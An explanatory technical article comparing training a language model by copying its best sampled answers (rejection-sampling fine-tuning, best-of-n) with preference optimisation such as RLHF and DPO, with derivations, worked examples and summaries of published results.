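# Training on the best answers versus training on preferences: where copying stops and when preference optimisation goes further

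## What are the two ways of training a model on judged answers?

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, on a much smaller scale, to give the kind of answers people want. Much of this later training relies on judgements. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a person, another model or an automatic check decides which are good. Developers commonly use these judgements in one of two ways. They can train the model to copy the best answer, or they can work out from comparisons what makes one answer better than another and train the model to produce more answers with those qualities. The two methods can produce different models from the same answers and the same judge, because only copying uses an existing answer as its target.

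The prompt, written x, is the question or instruction given to the model. The policy is the model under training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability, π(y | x), to every possible answer y to a prompt. It builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling an answer means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, so the same model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it was before a given training step.

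In the first row of a worked example from Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, a judge scores four sampled answers to one prompt. Answer A gets 0.7, B gets 0.3, C gets 0.5 and D gets 0.2.

### Copying the best answer

Picking A out of the four is best-of-n sampling, with n equal to 4. The method samples n answers, scores them all and keeps the top one. This does not train the model by itself. A developer can run it each time a user asks a question, generating n answers to show one.

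Rejection-sampling fine-tuning builds the gain from selecting the best answers into the model. In Lambert's outline, the developer chooses prompts and a judge, samples answers from the starting model, keeps the best and trains the starting model on them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, describes the procedure with a learned scoring model as the judge. Where answers are either right or wrong, as in mathematics, a filter can replace the ranking. *B-STaR* (2024) sets out a version in which the model trains on the sampled responses that reach the correct answer.

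The training step itself is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target answers. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood of the target:

L_SFT = −log π(A | x) = −[log π(a₁ | x) + log π(a₂ | x, a₁) + …]

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of answer A. The loss is 4.6 if the policy gives A a probability of 1 in 100, and 0.7 if the probability is 1 in 2. It reaches zero only when the policy is certain to produce A. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that the loss usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

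The loss therefore falls only when the model gives more probability to the exact tokens of A. Answers B, C and D do not appear in it, and neither does the size of A's lead. If all four answers were poor, the best of them would still be the target. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes maximising likelihood over a whole dataset as minimising the distance from the distribution of the data to that of the model. The ideal result is a policy that reproduces the kept answers in their original proportions, which is why copying has a cap.

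### Learning from the comparisons

The same four answers, ranked A, C, B, D, give six preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label marking the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. For InstructGPT, the system in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The pairs also contain information that copying discards, such as the fact that C beat D.

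To turn pairs into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. If the scores in the example are Bradley-Terry scores, A beats D only 62% of the time, which would mean the judge is rather noisy.

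The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score therefore changes no probability, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this holds even when the amount added varies from prompt to prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt therefore doesn't determine whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

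The formula is also an assumption about how people choose. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and Swamy and colleagues note that it is not reasonable when the data pool many raters. Raters who disagree about what makes a good answer may have no single score behind their choices.

A reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model in which developers have swapped the last layer, the one that gives next-token probabilities, for a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). It trains on preference pairs with this loss:

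L_RM = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers in a pair have equal scores, 0.47 when the chosen answer scores half a point higher, and 0.97 when it scores half a point lower. After training, the reward model can score any answer, including those no judge has compared.

The policy then trains against those scores. The usual objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty:

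maximise: average of r(x, y) over the policy's own answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers the new policy gives, measured in nats. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the reference policy gave an answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Best-of-n sampling also shifts the distribution of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact formula for the size of that shift, log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for four samples.

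The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers usually optimise the objective with reinforcement learning, often using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

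The objective has an exact solution on paper, and the solution makes the contrast with copying plain:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A to D were the only possible answers and the reference policy gave each of them 25%. With β at 1, the best policy gives A only 32%. With β at 0.1, it gives A 86% and C 12%, and B and D share the small remainder. A real policy can produce far more than four answers, and the formula applies to all of them. If a fifth answer, E, appears nowhere in the data but has a higher score than A, its probability grows by a larger factor than A's does. The SFT loss has no term for E. Preference optimisation might therefore go further than copying, but it might also go wrong, because E's score is only the reward model's estimate.

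### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and, in its standard form, without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution above around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

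L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)])

The chosen answer should gain more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. β log[π/π_ref] acts as an implicit reward, and pairs that this reward orders more wrongly have more influence on the update.

Unlike the SFT loss, the DPO loss sets no separate target for the probability of the chosen answer. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the probabilities of both answers often fall during training, with the rejected one falling further. Since probabilities add up to one, the lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, and the data don't determine which ones.

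Preference optimisation is any training on comparisons between answers, whether it uses a reward model or, like DPO, trains the policy directly.

### True and proxy reward, offline and online training

The true reward is the quality people care about, and the proxy reward is the reward model's learned score that stands in for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that nobody observes the true reward, only comparisons that depend on it. Researchers who want to measure both rewards therefore often use a substitute for the true one. Gao and colleagues use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and they train smaller reward models on these labels. The gold model then scores a policy trained against one of the smaller models. Plotting both scores can reveal overoptimisation, the stage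 at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

Copying has this problem too. A learned reward model's score is a proxy, so even if the model scored A highest of the four answers, C may be better.

Training methods also differ in where the answers come from. Offline training, such as standard DPO, uses a fixed set of answers. Online training samples new answers from the current policy, so the training data change as the policy does. *Llama 2* distinguishes its two algorithms by the policy they sample from. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes all its samples from the policy at the start of the round, while PPO samples from the policy that the previous update produced. The same paper acknowledges that repeating the round makes this distinction less sharp, because each new round begins from a better model.

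In most online training, a fixed reward model scores the new samples, so people don't have to judge them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also describes a more demanding variant, in which people keep labelling new samples and the developers periodically retrain the reward model.

### Three yardsticks for exceeding the data

Whether a policy has become better than its training data depends on the baseline. Lambert's full example has five prompts with four scored answers each, and the twenty scores give three different baselines.

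| Yardstick | What the policy's average score has to beat | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average training answer | The mean of all twenty scores | 0.51 |
| Best sampled answer to each prompt | The mean of the five top scores, one per prompt | 0.76 |
| Best answer anywhere in the set | The single highest score | 0.90 |

A policy that averages 0.6 on these prompts beats only the old model's average answer, while one that averages 0.8 also beats best-of-4 sampling from that model. Beating the best of n sampled answers gets harder as n grows. *Llama 2* plots the highest and median reward among up to 100 samples, and the highest keeps rising while the median stays flat.

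The best answer anywhere in the set is harder to define because it needs a scale on which answers to different prompts are comparable, and preference pairs within prompts do not provide one. A points total in a game does, and so does a gold model if one accepts its scores across prompts. Part of any gap may also reflect the prompts, since an easy question can earn a higher score than a hard one regardless of how good the answers are. Each of the three bars also has a true and a proxy version, and a policy can clear the proxy version without clearing the true one.

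Papers mix these standards, sometimes within a page. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) worked on video games and simulated robots. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, they sometimes write about outperforming the demonstrator and sometimes about outperforming the best demonstration. The demonstrator's usual level is close to an average, and the best demonstration is a much higher standard. Because every demonstration in a set is an attempt at the same task, the best demonstration is both the best answer to the prompt and the best in the set.

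*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) formally compares the model with the chosen answer to the prompt, although its phrase "beyond the strength of each individual data point" suggests a comparison with the best answer anywhere in the data. Its evidence on general quality consists of average benchmark scores. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares a chess model with the strongest player whose games it learned from, a standard that fits none of the three rows. A model can be stronger overall than every one of those players without ever finding a better move than the best ones in their games. Claims about exceeding the data are hard to compare unless the standard is clear, so each result below is given with the standard it uses.

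## Why does copying the best sampled answer cap performance?

The cap on copying follows from the SFT loss. Let q(y | x) be the probability that answer y ends up as the kept answer to prompt x. The average loss over the kept answers splits into two terms:

average of −log π(y | x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q) is the entropy of the kept answers, a measure of how varied they are. It doesn't depend on the policy, so training can only reduce the second term, the KL divergence from the kept answers to the policy. The minimum of that divergence is zero, which it reaches only when the policy gives every answer the same probability as q does. A policy that fits perfectly therefore has the same average score as the kept answers. In Lambert's five-prompt example, the winners average 0.76, so a perfect copy also averages 0.76. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) states that one round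 of training a model to imitate best-of-n makes it "only as good as best-of-N" of the starting model.

The derivation assumes a fixed set of kept answers, all from one round of sampling. Repeating the round with samples from the improved model raises the cap. The derivation also assumes that the model fits the kept answers exactly. In real training the fit is imperfect, and the model usually scores lower than the answers it copied. It can score higher if those answers contain scattered errors that cancel out across many examples, but the derivation assumes that this doesn't happen.

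### The distribution of winners

How high the cap sits depends on n. Let F(y) be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that score lower than y. Suppose the model has so many possible answers that it practically never gives the same one twice. Then y wins if it comes up in one of the n samples and the other n − 1 all score lower. Each of those others scores lower with probability F(y), which gives

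π_n(y | x) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y | x)

With 16 samples, the median answer (F = 0.5) becomes about 2,000 times rarer. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as common, and one at the 99th percentile 13.8 times as common. Only answers in the top 17% become more common. Since F can't exceed 1, no answer can become more than n times as common. If the starting model gives a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, a perfect copy of best-of-16 gives it at most 16 times in a million.

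*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the small correction the formula needs when answers repeat. The probability that y wins is the chance that all n samples score no higher than y, minus the chance that all n score strictly lower. Suppose again that A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, are the only possible answers and equally likely. Four samples will miss A 32% of the time, so A wins 68% of the time, C 25%, B 6% and D 0.4%. The average winner scores 0.62, compared with 0.43 for a single sample. More samples would bring that average closer to 0.7, but never above it.

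Beirami and colleagues also show that log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula for how far best-of-n moves from the starting model, is an upper bound and not the exact value Gao and colleagues take it to be. In the four-answer example, the true KL divergence is 0.59 nats rather than 0.64. The gap can become much larger when a model has only two equally likely outputs, because the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. For long answers, which almost never repeat, the formula is nearly exact. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at about 20 samples.

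### What more samples buy

To quantify the cap, suppose the quality of the starting model's answers follows a normal distribution. The expected gain from best-of-n is then the average maximum of n draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean. The win rate below is the chance that the best of n answers beats one new answer from the starting model. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

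| Samples per prompt | Expected gain (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 18,500 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 99.995% |

Each fourfold increase in samples adds a smaller gain than the one before. A gain of 2 standard deviations takes about 27 samples, a gain of 3 takes about 440, and a gain of 5 would take about two million. With n samples, the gain grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the number of samples must grow roughly as the exponential of half the squared gain. A developer with 10,000 training prompts would need to sample 185 million answers to set the cap at 4 standard deviations.

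Copying the best of n samples caps performance because n samples move the model only about log n nats from where it started. Best-of-n selection wastes little of that movement. Aouad and colleagues prove that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting model can gain more than σ√(2K). At the 4.55 nats that 256 samples produce, that limit is 3.02 standard deviations, and best-of-n reaches 2.83.

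Real scores aren't normally distributed, and many tasks have only right and wrong answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern for such tasks, in which the share of problems with at least one correct sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, across several kinds of checkable problem. The survey adds that a correct sample only helps if the judge picks it.

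### What copying throws away

The SFT loss doesn't reflect how much better A was, and it also weights all of A's tokens equally. If A won because its calculation was correct, training also raises the probability of its greeting and typos.

The loss also leaves out the losing answers, which carry a lot of information. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) measured the effect on dialogue and summarisation in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A model that copied the best answers perfectly would have beaten the starting model about 89% of the time, but fine-tuning on those answers brought only a marginal improvement. The model learned much more from the same samples when the loss contrasted the best answer with the worst. Like DPO, this contrastive loss could lower the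 probability of both answers, and that probability tended to shift to very long responses.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model can recover when its training data includes losing answers as well as winners. The simplest case pairs each winner with an independent answer from the starting model. With unlimited data, the learned reward is then log[π_n(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a constant, and it ranks every pair of answers correctly. By the formula for π_n, this reward equals (n − 1) log F(y), up to a constant.

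The scores reflect the order of the answers' quality more accurately than the size of the differences. As Pukdee and colleagues point out, the gap between two answers' scores grows with the share of the starting model's answers that fall between them. With n at 16, an answer at the 90th percentile scores 8.8 points above the median answer. An answer at the 99.99th percentile scores only 0.01 points above one at the 99.9th, even though the second pair is about half as far apart in quality as the first if quality is normally distributed. So even ideal data give a very weak signal about the order of answers that the starting model almost never produces. Raising n widens the gaps but also narrows the range of answers that the data compare.

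### When no sample is good, and when good samples don't mix

Selection can't help with a prompt on which every sample fails. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples will include a correct answer 1.6% of the time, and 256 samples 23% of the time. When none are correct, a filter that keeps only correct answers leaves the problem out of the training set, so the model learns nothing from the prompts it most needs to improve on.

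Lambert describes another selection rule, which keeps the highest-scoring answers in the whole set regardless of prompt. In his example, the top five average 0.78 instead of 0.76. Two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, so the higher average comes partly from dropping a prompt whose best sample scored only 0.6.

Copying can also fall well below the cap when the output is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. Developers often train such models by regression, minimising the squared distance to the target, and the best prediction is then the mean of the targets. Suppose half of the kept demonstrations avoid an obstacle by swerving one metre to the left, and half by swerving one metre to the right. For a prediction a, the average squared error is a² + 1, which is lowest at a = 0. The model therefore learns to drive straight into the obstacle, even though every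 demonstration avoided it.

The derivation of the cap still holds here, but the assumption of an exact fit fails because a model that outputs a single number can't represent two separate clusters of good actions. Language models avoid this failure by predicting a probability for each token, so they can give two good wordings half the probability each. In control tasks, developers can use a policy that generates varied outputs from random noise. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) trains such policies on the results of a best-of-100 search. The search simulates each candidate action, discards those that fail and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

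### Training a model to match best-of-n

In 2024, three groups tried to train a model to match best-of-n quality with a single sample, so that it wouldn't need to sample n answers to every question. This is called best-of-n distillation. The obvious method is SFT on the best sampled answers, but all three groups looked for something better.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(π_n ‖ π), which penalises the policy π for missing any answer that best-of-n (π_n) would give. A policy that can't fit the target exactly then spreads its probability too widely, including over poor answers. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_n), penalises the policy for giving answers that best-of-n would avoid, but it can make the policy collapse onto a few safe ones. *BOND* minimises a weighted mixture of the two. In a news summarisation test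 with n at 8, the mixture raised the reward ranking of the policy's answers about as much as the reverse divergence alone, while the SFT direction alone lagged behind. The full method repeats the step with a small n and a starting model that is updated during training, since applying best-of-n M times is equivalent to best-of-n^M.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) minimise only the reverse divergence, using PPO. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews and compared methods by win rate for a given KL divergence. Among the trained models, their method produced 50% of the points on the best achievable frontier, DPO 42% and ordinary PPO 4%. Running best-of-n itself on each prompt beat all of them, both here and in a second test on summaries. SFT on the winners moved too far from the starting model for the reward it gained.

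Gui and colleagues combine the SFT loss on the best of n answers with a loss that contrasts the best answer with the worst. The SFT term keeps the probability of the best answer from falling, and the contrastive term lets training use the worst answer too. On their two tasks, the combination came closer to best-of-n than either loss alone. DPO matched the combination's win rate only at settings that changed the answers far more, in some cases nearly doubling their length.

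All three methods aim to match best-of-n, so a better fit brings them closer to the cap without raising it. Later work has partly changed the goal. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps using best-of-n after training, and trains the model so that the best of its n answers is good, even if a typical answer isn't. *GoldenStart* (2026) applies distillation to policies that choose actions, and trains a second model to supply the random starting points that led to the best choices.

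### How efficient is best-of-n?

Two proofs suggest that no other policy could get much more reward than best-of-n for the same movement away from the starting model, so the cap doesn't seem to reflect a poor choice of target. Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence and compare it with best-of-n. The win rates differ most at n = 2, by less than one percentage point, and the difference shrinks as n grows.

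That result concerns win rate, which doesn't measure how much better an answer is. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for average reward. As answers get longer, best-of-n comes to match the policy with the highest average reward under a fixed limit on KL divergence. Their proof assumes that the model draws every token independently and that the reward adds up over tokens. No real language model meets these assumptions, so the result is best treated as an explanation of why best-of-n does so well in experiments, where it often beats reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

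The two policies aren't identical, however. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n exactly solves the usual KL-penalised objective if β equals 1/(n − 1) and the reward is replaced by log F(y), with a small correction for repeated answers. The maximum of log F(y) is zero, and any answer better than nearly everything the starting model writes is already close to it, so a far better answer gains almost nothing extra. With the ordinary reward, the incentive keeps growing as long as the score does. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method between the two, which picks one of the n samples at random but favours higher scores. As n grows, its output approaches the ordinary KL-penalised solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

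Both proofs also treat the judge's scores as the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) constructs cases where the judge gives the same top score to answers of very different true quality. No selection method can avoid a loss in those cases.

### Two ways past the cap

Best-of-n achieves close to the highest average score possible for its KL divergence from the starting model, so a policy that scores much higher has to move further from that model. One way to do this is to select more strongly than n samples allow. The solution to the KL-penalised objective, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, doesn't depend on n. If the starting model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this policy's average score is 1/β higher, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 1/(2β²) nats. With β at 0.25, the gain is 4 standard deviations and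 the divergence is 8 nats.

Online training can approach that policy in stages. Each update makes good answers more common, so the next samples start from a higher level, and no prompt needs 18,500 samples from the original model. In practice, though, reinforcement learning drifts further from the original model than best-of-n does for the same reward, as measured by KL divergence.

The other way past the cap is to rank answers correctly outside the range that the samples cover. Extra selection only helps if higher scores still mean better answers once the policy has left that range. A program that checks the final answer to a sum works on any answer, however unusual. A reward model has to infer the quality of new answers from the comparisons it was trained on, which requires some pattern linking the two. Aouad and colleagues analyse a simplified setting with no such pattern, in which each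 answer's quality is independent of the others. There, the best guess about any answer missing from the comparisons is that it is average. However far the policy moves, the possible gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A reward model can escape that limit only if good answers share features that it can learn from ordinary ones.

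## When can copying do better than the answers it copies?

A model that exactly copies a fixed set of answers scores no better on average than those answers. Developers can get past this limit by sampling from the trained model differently, or by replacing the answers with new ones as the model improves. The limit applies only to the prompts in the set. On new prompts, the model can do much better or much worse than expected, and researchers disagree about which is more common.

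### Errors that cancel out

Temperature, τ, is a setting that controls how random a model's samples are. To sample at temperature τ, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Near zero, it almost always picks its most likely option.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low temperature can outperform every source it copies. Suppose three chess players supply equal numbers of games. One is an expert in openings, one in middlegames and one in endgames. The three kinds of position are equally common, and each position has ten possible moves, one of which is best. Each player always finds the best move in their own speciality and picks at random elsewhere, so each finds it 40% of the time. A model that copies all three gives the best move a probability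 of 40% in every position, but gives each of the nine bad moves only 6.7%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the best move's probability to 80%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero.

Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the players. At a temperature of 1, the copy can't beat the best player, because its average reward is the average of the players' rewards. Zhang and colleagues also show that a low-temperature copy can beat a single player it learned from, if that player usually makes the best choice and errs at random.

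The vote fails when most of the sources share an error. Suppose two of the three players always fall for the same endgame trap and the third always avoids it. The copy falls for it 67% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, 80% of the time at 0.5, and almost every time near zero.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games from Lichess, an online chess site, using only games by players rated below a certain limit. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. A model with a limit of 1,500 didn't exceed its limit. They suggest that its training games were too similar. They did find less variety in that dataset's moves, but three datasets are too few to establish the cause. For the model with a limit of 1,000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points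 on average. Most of the gain came from a few positions, which fits the idea that a low temperature helps the model avoid blunders.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of new solutions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalisation. In the paper's tests with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped models outperform their sources.

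Cancelling errors probably helps less with answers chosen by best-of-n. They all come from one model and one judge, so they are likely to share many errors. If the judge favours long answers, for example, it will do so on every prompt. Long answers are also almost never identical, so there is no majority answer to choose. A low temperature only favours the most likely token at each step.

### New samples every round

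Expert iteration repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning, drawing each round's answers from the newly improved model. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe two versions. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples several answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and continues training the current model. STaR samples one answer per problem and restarts training from the original model each round. Like STaR, *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, restarts from the same base model each round, and it adds the newly verified recordings to those from earlier rounds.

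Each round of copying raises the cap because the next samples come from a better model. If quality is normally distributed, a perfect copy of best-of-64 gains 2.34 standard deviations. Splitting the same 64 samples per prompt into four rounds of best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-65,536, which gains about 4.3 standard deviations. Real gains are smaller because no copy is perfect and a learned judge's errors can build up from round to round.

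For problems with a right answer, a model that copies one correct sample can reach a perfect score on that problem. Further rounds help mainly by producing correct answers to harder problems. Sixteen samples will rarely include a correct answer to a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 1 in 50, the chance of finding a correct answer among the 16 rises to 28%. At a success rate of 1 in 10, the chance is 81%.

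Progress stalls when no sample passes the filter and training on other problems doesn't help. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that their base models struggled to earn any reward until after brief training on worked solutions.

A model usually needs outside information to get past this point. STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks the model to write the reasoning that leads to it. *UFT* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a supervised loss on hints to help the model learn things it wouldn't discover through its own attempts.

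### Copying as a lower bound on reinforcement learning

Expert iteration looks a lot like reinforcement learning, and Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, draw on older work to make the connection precise. Let the reward R be 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The policy's average reward, J, can be written as an average over samples from the reference policy:

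J(π) = average of R(y) · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Any positive number z is at least 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

J(π) ≥ average of R(y) · log π(y | x) + a constant

The constant doesn't depend on π. The rest is the share of samples that pass multiplied by the average log-probability of the accepted answers, which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. Lowering the SFT loss on filtered answers therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward.

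That lower bound is exact when the policy equals the reference policy, and becomes looser as the two move apart. If an accepted answer becomes ten times as likely, its ratio is 10, but the bound counts only 3.3. If an accepted answer's probability falls towards zero, the bound falls without limit, even if the policy has replaced that answer with a better one. SFT therefore strongly favours policies that keep giving every accepted answer. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that training without negative examples keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data and limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples.

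Qin and Springenberg use the example of two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. A policy that pulls each lever equally often averages 0.75 per pull. A third of its successful pulls are on the left, so a model that copies only those successes pulls left a third of the time and averages 0.83. The best policy never pulls left and averages 1. Sampling from the new model and copying its successes raises the average to 0.90, and another round raises it to 0.94, because each round halves the odds of pulling left.

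Qin and Springenberg's proposed improvement, importance-weighted SFT, gives more weight to accepted answers that the policy has already made more likely. In the lever example, a weight equal to the ratio of the new probability to the original one has the same effect as another round of sampling. But weighting can't add answers that are missing from the data, and extreme weights make training unstable, so Qin and Springenberg limit them. A model trained with their method scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and outperformed ordinary SFT on the same data. The test has only 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its results were too noisy.

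SFT can also be seen as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the SFT update is the one reinforcement learning would make if the target answer earned a reward of 1/π(y | x) and every other answer earned nothing. This reward grows as the model becomes less likely to produce the target. Dynamic fine-tuning offsets this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that this helps on some reasoning tasks but is unstable on others.

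### Training on answers a program can check

Mathematics problems with known answers allow a cleaner comparison between copying and reinforcement learning, because a program can check the final answer without a learned reward model. Xiong and colleagues trained two small open models on such problems, sampling four answers per prompt. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, while the other methods also used the wrong ones.

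One of these methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and only one of four answers is correct, the correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Reinforce, an older and simpler method, uses the rewards of 1 and −1 directly.

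The table gives average accuracy across three mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not reported |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ is RAFT with two techniques borrowed from PPO. It corrects for how the policy has changed since generating the samples, and it limits the size of each update. It came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other, without training on any wrong answers. All of these methods used new samples throughout training, so the results don't show that copying a fixed set of answers works equally well.

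Xiong and colleagues then tested which parts of GRPO matter. When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, each answer's reward equals the group average, so the prompt has no effect on GRPO's update. Reinforce lowers the probability of all four answers, with no correct answer to move towards. Removing these prompts improved Reinforce the most in the LLaMA tests. Removing prompts with only correct answers helped much less, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds of prompt, matched GRPO.

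Wrong answers still seemed to help later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues changed the update limits to allow larger increases in probability, RAFT++ kept more variety and its later results improved. Training only on correct answers can therefore stall even when many samples pass the filter, because new samples are too similar to old ones. *CUA-Master* switches to reinforcement learning after its rounds of SFT for a related reason, to get past a plateau.

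### What wrong answers add

A wrong answer is more useful when training can identify where it went wrong. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) first trained models on problems and solutions written by the much stronger GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Doubling the amount of this data cut the error rate on the harder of two mathematics tests by only about 3%.

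Training on the smaller model's own correct solutions worked as well as doubling the number of problems. Even with one solution per problem, the model did better with its own solutions than with those from the stronger models. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the model's own solutions being easier to fit, because they are closer to what it would already write.

Adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on the easier test it made results worse. The checker tested only the final answer, so some accepted solutions contained wrong or irrelevant steps. To test whether these steps caused the decline, Setlur and colleagues inserted more of them into solutions that still reached the right answer. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had produced them.

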